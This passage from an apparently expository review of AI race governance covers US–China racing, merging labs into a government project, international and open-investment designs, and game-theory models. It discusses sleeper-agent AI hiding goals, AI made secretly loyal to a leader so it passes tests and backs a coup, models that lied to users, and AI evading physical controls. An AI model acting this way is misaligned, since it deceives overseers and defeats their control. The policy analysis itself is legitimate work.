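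Such defences would be expensive. Mueller explains in his chapter that a country pays most of the cost in advance, while an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Duplicating facilities and tightening security would also slow AI research. Threatening to retaliate costs less but may not be believed, so he adds a third approach, reassurance and rewards, such as sharing technology with a rival that leaves American AI alone.

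Defences can also worsen the security dilemma. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry so that a surprise attack could not destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see such protection as a drastic escalation, because it would let a country build superintelligence without interference. Chinese leaders might find the American promise of restraint more convincing if they could still see what American laboratories were doing. Resilience therefore works best with inspections. Hospitals, power grids and water systems are better places to start than secret data centres, because protecting them threatens nobody.

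### Whether faster development would steady relations

Sarah Kreps argues for almost the opposite of a slowdown in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but can't judge how close their rivals are. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. In her view, getting through the period before AGI quickly, and in a way rivals could observe, would leave less time for mistakes.

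Kreps also expects AGI to help governments understand each other. Before imposing a blockade, for example, leaders could use it to estimate how the other side would react and where the conflict might spread. Countries would keep their own systems but could agree on common ways of testing forecasts. If rivals made roughly the same predictions about a move's consequences, they would be less likely to start a war by miscalculation.

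Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagrees in the next chapter. He thinks speed itself is dangerous, and points to evidence that competition was already making AI companies less careful. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change, but thinks competition also contributed.

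Kreps's argument supports openness much more strongly than it supports speed. A slow approach to AGI would be less frightening too if rivals could see each other's progress, and a race tends to make countries more secretive. She acknowledges that a country could be at a disadvantage if it disclosed its progress and its rival did not, and she suggests small, verifiable steps, such as tracking compute and energy use. Her case for speed also assumes that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Cutting 20 years of uncertainty to 10 might prevent several crises. If AGI is only a few years away, as many experts now expect, going faster would remove little uncertainty and leave less time for safety researchers and diplomats, who badly need it.

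## One government project, several companies or an international body

If the United States and its allies lead, they still have to decide who will train the most advanced models. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading companies will merge into a government-led project by 2027 or 2028. He says they will agree to this "voluntarily", and the quotation marks are his. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the companies might form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. The researchers would not necessarily become government employees. He compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing, and expects companies to develop civilian products once the most dangerous period is over.

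He thinks the change will come suddenly, as the response to Covid did. In early March 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending. A frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in a leading company, could have a similar effect. His forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong.

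Aschenbrenner also thinks a merger would be the least bad option. He doesn't want a chief executive to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and he expects ordinary regulation to be too slow for an intelligence explosion. The people in charge might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run over ambiguous safety tests, just as spies report that China has stolen the model. He is confident that competing startups would handle this worse than a government, but not that a government would handle it well.

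### Whether a merger is inevitable

In a December 2024 analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider a merger plausible but not inevitable. They respond to three reasons for expecting one.

If training runs become expensive enough, few companies will be able to afford them, but there could still be more than one. For example, if developing AGI cost $200 billion and customers would pay $500 billion for it, two companies could each spend the $200 billion, split the market and make a $50 billion profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and competition may produce enough innovation to justify paying for the same research twice.

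A second possibility is that one company's AI improves itself so quickly that the company gains a decisive strategic advantage over the others. Hadshar and Davidson think regulators could prevent this by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. Regulators could also make it sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. A tenfold difference is about a year's progress at the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate. But the rule would have to work during an intelligence explosion, when the leader would gain the most by breaking it.

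The third reason is that the government will want control for national security. It could get a great deal of control without merging the companies. A commenter on Forethought's analysis expects the government to use emergency powers, new laws or a quiet visit from a federal agent, and to leave the companies separate because officials will believe a merger would slow them down.

### Competition among Western companies

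The clearest benefit of a single project is that it has no domestic competitor to beat. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a merger would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams within one project can race each other too, and a regulator could restrain separate companies, for instance by approving or refusing each significantly larger training run. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research and build products that customers trust.

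One commenter on the analysis argued that more projects would mean more risk even if nobody hurried, because each might build a misaligned AGI and a single one could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each project independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this way, the total risk is 5% with one project and about 23% with five. The commenter thinks destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so an aligned AGI built three months earlier might not help much.

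Davidson replied that one good project could also make the others safer, either by finding a way to align AI and sharing it, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI systems to scheme for power. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable research to their competitors. Davidson also conceded that the balance could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. This is a large concession, since superintelligence could presumably design them, and it suggests that several projects may be safer now but fewer may be safer later.

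The two returned to the subject after several companies had released models that blatantly lied to their users. Many customers, including the commenter, had switched to these models anyway because they were more capable. Both now had less faith that customers would reward safety. Davidson ended the exchange thinking that two projects are probably better than either one or six. A government could reduce the number of developers without creating a monopoly.

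They also disagreed about what counts as centralisation. Hadshar and Davidson say development is centralised only when a single project does the basic training of advanced models. The commenter thinks that any regulator strong enough to stop companies from racing would be a form of centralisation. Such a regulator would have great power, but it would have no superintelligence of its own to help it keep that power.

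### Competition with China

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is on track to reach human-level AI in 24 months and China in 30. If American companies pooled their chips and got there in 18 months, the lead would grow from 6 months to 12. The merged project could then spend most of a year on safety before building anything more powerful. For this reason, Hadshar and Davidson think going faster early on could reduce racing later, when caution matters most.

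But China would probably respond. If it also pooled its chips and reached human-level AI in 20 months, the American lead would be only 2 months, shorter than before the merger. Beijing could reasonably take an American merger as evidence that Washington considers AGI decisive and intends to dominate. China might then put more effort into stealing American models, blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips, or merge its own companies, perhaps more efficiently than the United States could.

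A large merged government project could also be bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. A president who had justified the project as the way to beat China would struggle politically to pause it, even with a long lead. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect unclear, but their best guess is that racing with China would intensify.

A commenter on the analysis objected that Hadshar and Davidson were comparing an advanced merged project with less advanced companies at the same date. China's reasons for stealing a model depend on what the model can do, so the fair comparison is with separate companies that have reached the same level as the merged project. They answered that the American government's decision to merge the companies would itself make China try harder, whatever the models could do. The commenter found this plausible but said the effect would then depend on why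 the government had acted. A merger that Washington presented as a safety measure might alarm Beijing less than one it presented as a bid to win. Hadshar and Davidson thought the second kind much more likely.

Other commenters expected a merger to slow AI development considerably. Hadshar and Davidson had seen a slowdown as a drawback because it could shorten the American lead. For someone who thinks alignment needs many more years, it may be the best argument for a merger. A single project would also be easier to stop, since fewer people would have to agree.

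The risk that a merger would provoke China depends on how hard China is already pushing for superintelligence. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI doubt that the Chinese Communist Party could push much harder than it already does, in which case a merger would have little effect on China's effort. But Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race, and if so, a merger could lead it to start.

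### Concentration of power

A merger would put all the companies' chips and staff under one organisation and remove the competitors best able to notice if it misbehaved. Everyone else would probably have worse AI as well. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models soon and at a reasonable price, whereas a monopoly can charge a lot for an old model and keep the best one for itself. Hadshar and Davidson add that a single project would be closer to the White House, because several projects would have to share the president's limited attention.

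The government could try to prevent these problems through the project's design, for instance by choosing the restrained kind of merger, in which private companies adapt and sell the project's models. It could also require the project to disclose what its AI can do, and forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company with competitors loses customers if it keeps its best model to itself, but a monopoly that promises to share its models loses nothing by breaking the promise unless somebody can punish it.

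They conclude that a single project would concentrate power, though how much depends on its design and on how concentrated power would become without it. This is the main reason their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good. They hold that guess loosely and are more confident that the answer is unclear. They also believe that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen.

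Hadshar and Davidson's guess depends heavily on how likely they think humans are to lose control of AI. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. One commenter argued that the distribution of power among humans matters only if humans keep control, so someone who expected them to lose it would care much more about how careful the first project was than about how many projects there were. They replied that this would not settle the question, because a merger could worsen the race with China and so make losing control more likely.

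If separate American companies were on course to leave China far behind, a merger could even spread power more widely by slowing them enough for China to keep up, so that no single country dominated. Hadshar and Davidson mention this unlikely case for completeness and give it little weight. A government would be unlikely to merge the companies for that purpose.

### Protection against theft

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best specialists. But it would attract more determined attacks, and sooner, perhaps before its defences were ready. It might also employ more people whom spies could try to recruit. In an example Hadshar and Davidson gave their commenters, three companies with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000, more than three times as many people in total.

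They think a merger would make models harder to steal but give China more reason to try, and they cannot tell which effect would be larger. They are more hopeful that it would stop weaker thieves, who would face the same stronger defences without China's added motivation. A merger might therefore do more to keep AI away from terrorists than to protect the American lead.

Several commenters thought this underestimated the advantage of a single project, because a thief only needs to get into the least secure company. In one commenter's illustration, a spy agency has a 50% chance of breaking into a merged project. If it spreads its effort across three companies, its chance of breaking into each falls to 33%, but its chance of breaking into at least one is 70%. To match the merged project's 50% risk, each company would have to limit its own risk to about 21%.

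Hadshar and Davidson replied that what matters is whether security is good enough, and that the American government could probably protect between two and five projects to a very high standard. This is plausible for protections such as sharing warnings about hackers, but less so for anything that needs a small number of highly skilled people to work on it full time.

### What Gladstone AI found

*America's Superintelligence Project* makes the most detailed security case for government involvement. The Harrises spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces members, and visited a data centre with some of them. One researcher told them that colleagues jokingly called their own company "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of its work.

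A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone copy the weights of the company's most valuable model without anyone noticing. The researcher said managers knew about the flaws but did not fix them for months. Some secrets would be even easier to steal, because they are ideas. Researchers told the Harrises that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

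The data centres were vulnerable too. A former special forces operator said that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy an essential component of a facility that had cost about $2 billion, and the site's security lead estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. The Harrises also warn that many American data centres depend on Chinese-made electrical equipment, which could contain hidden ways to sabotage them.

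The Harrises recommend building new data centres far from cities, making essential parts in the United States or allied countries, and having the National Security Agency work directly with AI companies. Staff would undergo much stricter background checks and continuous monitoring. These measures would slow the project and make it lose talent. They say Chinese intelligence pressures researchers through relatives and property in China, but that Chinese researchers are also essential to American AI. The Harrises want a faster and more thorough vetting system so that the project can still hire foreign experts.

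The most aggressive proposal combines the project with operations to delay and disrupt Chinese AI. The Harrises argue that defence alone will fail, since an enemy could destroy a secure data centre and force researchers to move their work to a less secure one, where it would be easier to steal. They accept that such operations could lead to escalation. They also say the project would use too much electricity to hide, and they expect China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying to sabotage the American effort.

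Outsiders cannot fully check this evidence because most of the witnesses are anonymous and the Harrises blacked out many of the technical details. Their claim that China has penetrated every leading company is a judgement by security professionals rather than a list of proven cases. Some public cases support them, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI secrets for Chinese firms. The Harrises also found that most companies had improved their security somewhat since early 2024, but not enough to stop a determined government.

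Even if all these claims are true, they are a stronger argument for better security than for a merger. The Harrises list measures that the United States could take without a national project, and most of their recommendations would work for three companies as well as for one. Several companies with secure data centres would also be harder to sabotage, since an attack on one would leave the others running. The argument for a merger is stronger if security expertise and equipment are so scarce that the government can protect only one site properly.

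The Harrises don't want the government to run the project from day to day. Most of the officials and specialists they interviewed thought the government would run it badly. They suggest a partnership in which companies build the AI and private investors pay for much of it in return for a share of the profits. The Department of Energy would probably supervise, and the government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund.

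### Coups and secret loyalties

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. The first is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and a government in a hurry might buy them without deciding how they should respond to illegal orders. The robots could then carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse.

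AI systems could also be made secretly loyal to one person. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of a company's researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the armed forces buy AI that passes every test but will support a coup. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. If a project is far ahead of everyone else, outside inspectors may lack the tools to find such a loyalty.

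The third route is exclusive access. If a few people had millions of superhuman AI systems and everyone else had much weaker ones, those few could use their systems to design weapons, hack military computers or plan a political takeover. They might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Private companies could go wrong in all of these ways, and Aschenbrenner uses this danger to argue for a government project. He thinks chief executives with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He trusts the checks that already stop the American armed forces from seizing power, such as courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders. By contrast, the arrangements that AI companies made to govern themselves failed at their first test.

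One of his own points weakens his comparison with the armed forces. He notes that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the cooperation of employees, because AI would already have replaced most of them. For the same reason, the head of a government project might not need obedient generals.

Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid a single project unless it is necessary to reduce some other risk, and to build safeguards against coups into any such project from the start. It also recommends that AI systems refuse to help with a coup or insert secret loyalties, and that independent groups test whether they refuse. Several organisations should have access to the best models. Armed forces should buy AI from more than one supplier, and no one should command enough military AI to take over the country alone.

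### Which checks would survive

A leader who wanted to seize power would try to remove these protections. Forethought argues that one person couldn't remove some of them, such as government oversight and terms of use that the technology itself enforces. This argument is more convincing when companies and the government are separate. If an independent company builds a rule against coups into the AI it sells to the army, a president who wants to remove the rule has to persuade or force the company. In a government project, the president may already control the people who write the rule.

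Congress could keep some control by confirming the project's leaders, as Aschenbrenner suggests, and by withholding funding, though withholding funding would matter less once the project could earn its own money. Whistleblowers could warn the public only while the project still employed people who understood what it was doing. Courts could rule against the project's leaders, but the rulings would work only if somebody enforced them.

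The Harrises suggest safeguards modelled on nuclear weapons controls, including a requirement that several people approve major decisions. They would also stop anyone from using the most persuasive models alone, in case the AI manipulated its operator. These are good rules for the early stages, when humans still run most of the project. The rules would offer much less protection if all the approvers wanted the same thing, or if one of them controlled the AI that checked the approvals.

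A check on the project is most likely to survive if whoever holds it is outside the project and has either comparable AI or physical control over something the project needs. A second company would have comparable AI. An allied government might have physical control, for instance if the project's data centres were on its territory. Either check could fail, because two companies could collude and a superintelligence might find a way around physical controls. But both would be harder to remove than a promise or an internal rule, which is also the main argument for involving other countries.

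### An international project

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes one version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a worldwide satellite network and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries essential for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the AI and ban anyone from training similarly advanced models elsewhere on their territory.

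The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values the AI should have and whether to release it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders to pass one.

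To protect the smaller members, half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards would make it much harder for an American president to take over the project. They would work only if nobody had secretly kept a full copy of the weights, and if the other governments were brave enough to use the switches against their most powerful ally.

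MacAskill thinks the other countries have some bargaining power to get this agreement. They could refuse to sell the United States chipmaking equipment, stop their citizens from working on American projects or threaten to start a project of their own. He admits that these steps look far-fetched today, but governments might act differently if they thought they were about to lose all influence over the future. The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips in return for giving up fairly little control.

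Forethought's companion note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains why the constitution of such a project could matter so much. Someone has to decide which rules an AGI will follow and who can change them, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion then gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, the board alone would decide whether to give any power back, so it would in effect be the world's government for a time.

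This would happen only if the intelligence explosion were very fast, lasted long enough and took place largely inside the project. Fearon's arguments about nuclear deterrence are a reason to doubt the most extreme version, but Forethought thinks the possibility is serious enough to affect the design. Voting shares should be fixed, because a country might otherwise create millions of digital citizens and outvote the rest. The arrangement should also be temporary. In MacAskill's draft treaty, it would last until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first, and the members would then negotiate a permanent one with the help of better AI.

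Forethought also uses this scenario to argue for a coalition of democracies rather than a project that includes every country. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from several hundred million people to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. In a survey in 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military could be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

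The first calculation is a good argument against a dictatorship but a poor one for excluding most of the world. About nine in ten people would have no say in what might become their government, even if a factor of ten may look small beside a factor of 100 million. The better argument is that the United States would probably refuse to join a fully global project, and the result could be an American project instead. MacAskill calls the restricted membership unjust and defends it only as possibly the best arrangement that the United States would accept.

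### Private companies with shareholders around the world

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests leaving development to private companies but letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing dangerous models. It would also promise not to nationalise them or take away foreigners' shares. Bostrom doesn't say whether there should be one such company or several. If there were to be one, the government could help it buy up or hold back its competitors.

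He argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, since only 4.2% of the world's population lives in the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal share of influence over a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For shares owned around the world, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92.

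On this measure Bostrom's model is slightly more equal, but the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth and could therefore buy much of the influence. American voters also don't need to be rich to vote a president out. Bostrom replies that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares on behalf of people who can't afford them, and that poor people would have even less influence over an American project or a company with only a few owners.

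The model's main advantage is that it relies on existing laws and habits. Investors know what a share is, courts know how to protect it, and rich and powerful people in many countries would lose money if a government seized the company. Bostrom also proposes physical protection. The company's data centres could be designed to run only while enough countries kept sending them coded messages, so a large group of countries could shut them down but no single foreign country could.

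Bostrom's protection against government seizure conflicts with the need for government control in an emergency. He accepts that regulation may be too slow for an intelligence explosion, and suggests regular meetings with senior officials, government representatives inside the company or even a public-private partnership. Each would make it easier for the government to step in when it needed to, but also to take over.

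He is sceptical of a "CERN for AI" because it would need enormous public funding, take a long time to set up and have to keep secrets among staff from many countries. He also notes that a project modelled on either CERN or Intelsat would not by itself prevent rival projects. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries responded to Intelsat by building their own satellite network.

### How the designs compare

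The table compares the four designs. The entries for several companies assume strong regulation, since this is the version that Hadshar and Davidson defend.

| | One American project | Several regulated companies | MacAskill's international project | Bostrom's open investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | American voters have a say through elected leaders | Voters influence the rules, and owners make most decisions | Member governments share major decisions | Influence goes to shareholders and the host government |
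| Speed | Gains from pooled chips, possible losses from bureaucracy | Fast, with little need for new institutions | Training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger, but slower decisions | Can start at once, because the companies exist |
| Safety | Can pause without losing to a domestic competitor | Depends on a regulator that can slow every company | A temporary monopoly gives time to pause | Like a monopoly with one company, or a regulated market with several |
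| China | Outside, with reason to fear American dominance | Outside, but without the signal that a merger would send | May join without founder status, or receive benefits if it stops training advanced models | May buy shares, and probably continues its own work |

No design gives China equal control. MacAskill would invite it to join, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. If China stayed outside but stopped training advanced models, it would receive cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it did neither, members would cut it off from trade in AI. Beijing might see little difference between MacAskill's plan and Amodei's coalition, since the United States would still have most of the votes.

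Bostrom would let Chinese investors own perhaps a fifth of an American company. He admits that this would not make China give up its own projects today, though it might make them less urgent, or help persuade China to drop them if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous. Under his model, however, the United States could still refuse to sell China advanced chips, and dividends would do little to reassure a government that feared losing its ability to defend itself.

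In the discussion of Forethought's analysis, one participant suggested that the case for merging American and Chinese projects is probably stronger than the case for merging American companies, because Washington can regulate a race between its own companies but no government can regulate one between the two countries. Another participant doubted that a joint project could stay secure, because each country would have reason to pass what it learned to a secret programme at home. The Harrises found that no national security professional they interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They still recommended developing chips that could prove whether a country was keeping an agreement, so that the two sides could cooperate without trusting each other.

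## What game-theory models of the race show

Whether the United States should race, merge its AI companies or offer China a deal depends partly on how China would respond, and China's leaders have to consider the American response in the same way. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. The modeller specifies the players, the options each one has, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how much the player wants that result. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. When a whole concert audience stands up to see better, nobody gets a better view, but anyone who sits down again sees nothing.

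### One race, three possible games

In a simple model, two equally matched countries can each race to superintelligence or hold back. For illustration, winning alone is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and each country gets 50 if both hold back. If both race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 on average. A disaster, such as losing control of the AI, is worth minus 100 to both countries, whichever causes it.

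Suppose one country races alone and the risk of disaster is 10%. The racing country has a 90% chance of getting 100 and a 10% chance of getting minus 100, for an average of 80. The country that holds back gets either 0 or minus 100, for an average of minus 10. The table shows one country's payoffs at three levels of risk.

| Illustrative payoffs | Prisoner's dilemma: 10% risk if one races, 30% if both do | Stag hunt: 30% and 50% | Harmony: 30% and 60% |
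|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both race | 5 | −25 | −40 |
| It holds back alone | −10 | −30 | −30 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 5, although each would have got 50 if both had held back.

In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Racing alone now brings only 40, so a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If it expects its rival to race, it should also race, because racing brings minus 25 and holding back brings minus 30. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that global AI competition resembles a stag hunt more than a race.

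In the harmony game, holding back is better even if the rival races. Joining the race would double the risk of disaster from 30% to 60%, which outweighs the benefit of an even chance of winning.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, gives the risk of disaster at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If mutual restraint is worth 0, this threshold is W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a disaster. The threshold is 50% if W and D are equal, 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is 99 times W. In the table above it is 25%, because mutual restraint is worth 50 rather than 0.

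The post adds that this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose. That is correct, but the worse losing would be, the more the two countries must trust each other to hold back. In the stag hunt above, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back too. If losing were worth minus 50 instead of 0, that chance would have to be more than about 73%. So two countries that would both prefer to stop could still race because each fears being dominated by the other.

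### How teams trade safety for speed

A real developer can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which most later work builds on, models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winning team's safety level; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 that takes full precautions scores minus 0.1 and loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.2 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

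Building a working AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If another team succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams do not care who wins when enmity is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1. The two-country table above has an enmity of 0.5, because losing is halfway between disaster and winning.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). With five bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

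Teams that know only their own capability take larger risks when they are weak. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second-best team divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.5. This supports the argument that a lead allows time for caution, but greater enmity reduces the safety that a given lead provides.

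With μ at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. A higher μ makes it safer, because a team gains less by cutting precautions when skill largely decides the winner. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals, because a team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

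In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their capabilities until release. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if that risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high, even without government enforcement. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Hiding capabilities makes restraint harder because a firm that speeds up can build a large lead before its rival reacts.

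Both results can be right. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, so information can frighten them but cannot help them keep an agreement. Firms that can respond to each other need information to know whether their rivals are still holding back. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops, and poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give up. Openness therefore helps countries trying to keep an agreement, but may make things worse if they don't intend to reach one.

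### What this implies for merging projects

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In every column of their results above, the risk is lower with two teams than with five. However, a merger of American companies would leave the Chinese competitor in place and might make it more hostile.

Suppose four American companies and one Chinese company compete with an enmity of 0.5. The American companies merge, leaving two teams, but Beijing sees the merger as a bid for dominance and enmity rises to 1. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the risk falls only from 45% to 42%. If each team knows only its own, the risk falls from 44% to 33%. A merger could therefore lose most of its benefit if it made the two countries much more hostile. The model also gives all teams the same enmity, but American companies may be less hostile to one another than to a Chinese project.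 If so, the merger would end only the milder rivalries.

Adding teams occasionally lowers the risk. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take large risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

A project that included every country would have no rival to make it cut precautions, so the model supports an international project that includes China much more strongly than a national one. The model's payoffs do not depend on what the winner does to its own citizens, so it leaves out the main objection to both kinds of project. It also assumes that full precautions remove all danger, though nobody knows how to do that.

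*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation can therefore help in some circumstances. But a national project would probably also bring in much new public money, and in this model more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Whether they also make it more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

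### Repeated play, sabotage and new weapons

Countries make repeated choices during the race. In many games, repetition encourages cooperation because a player that cheats in one round can expect punishment in a later one. But the arrival of AGI may end the game, leaving no later round in which to punish cheating.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. A country benefits from accelerating alone if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For instance, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone gains a country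 16 before c is subtracted. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 16 and resembles a stag hunt if c is above 16.

In a repeated version of the game, the countries invest year after year until AGI arrives. Suppose that c is 6, so the net temptation to accelerate is 10, and that until AGI arrives a country earns 2 more a year at the normal pace than by accelerating. If each country has to keep to the pace it chooses, mutual restraint is stable when the chance of AGI arriving in any year is 10%, but not when it is 50%. Restraint would then be hardest to sustain when AGI is close, unless leaders also became more afraid of the risks. If accelerating earns more before AGI arrives, as it may well for companies with impatient customers, the wait gives these countries no reason to hold back.

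*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, builds up a series of games between the United States and China. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will prevent a race, but in this game both countries carry out the sabotage.

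Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which a breakthrough in AGI might produce), repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. Repeated play does not help because a country that expects a new weapon to settle the contest this year has little reason to fear punishment next year. The outlook improves only when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others. These could make it possible for the two to cooperate on nonproliferation.

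### When a moratorium would be in both countries' interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that even a selfish state may prefer a moratorium. Their two players are a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing reduces the risk to zero but makes the country less likely to win. A country's expected payoff is:

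P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the country's own safety level and r is its rival's. Each is 1 if that side pauses and 0.85 if it races. A safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1 and almost as much as the winner if W is close to 0. C is the harm from losing control, in the same units as the value of a safe win.

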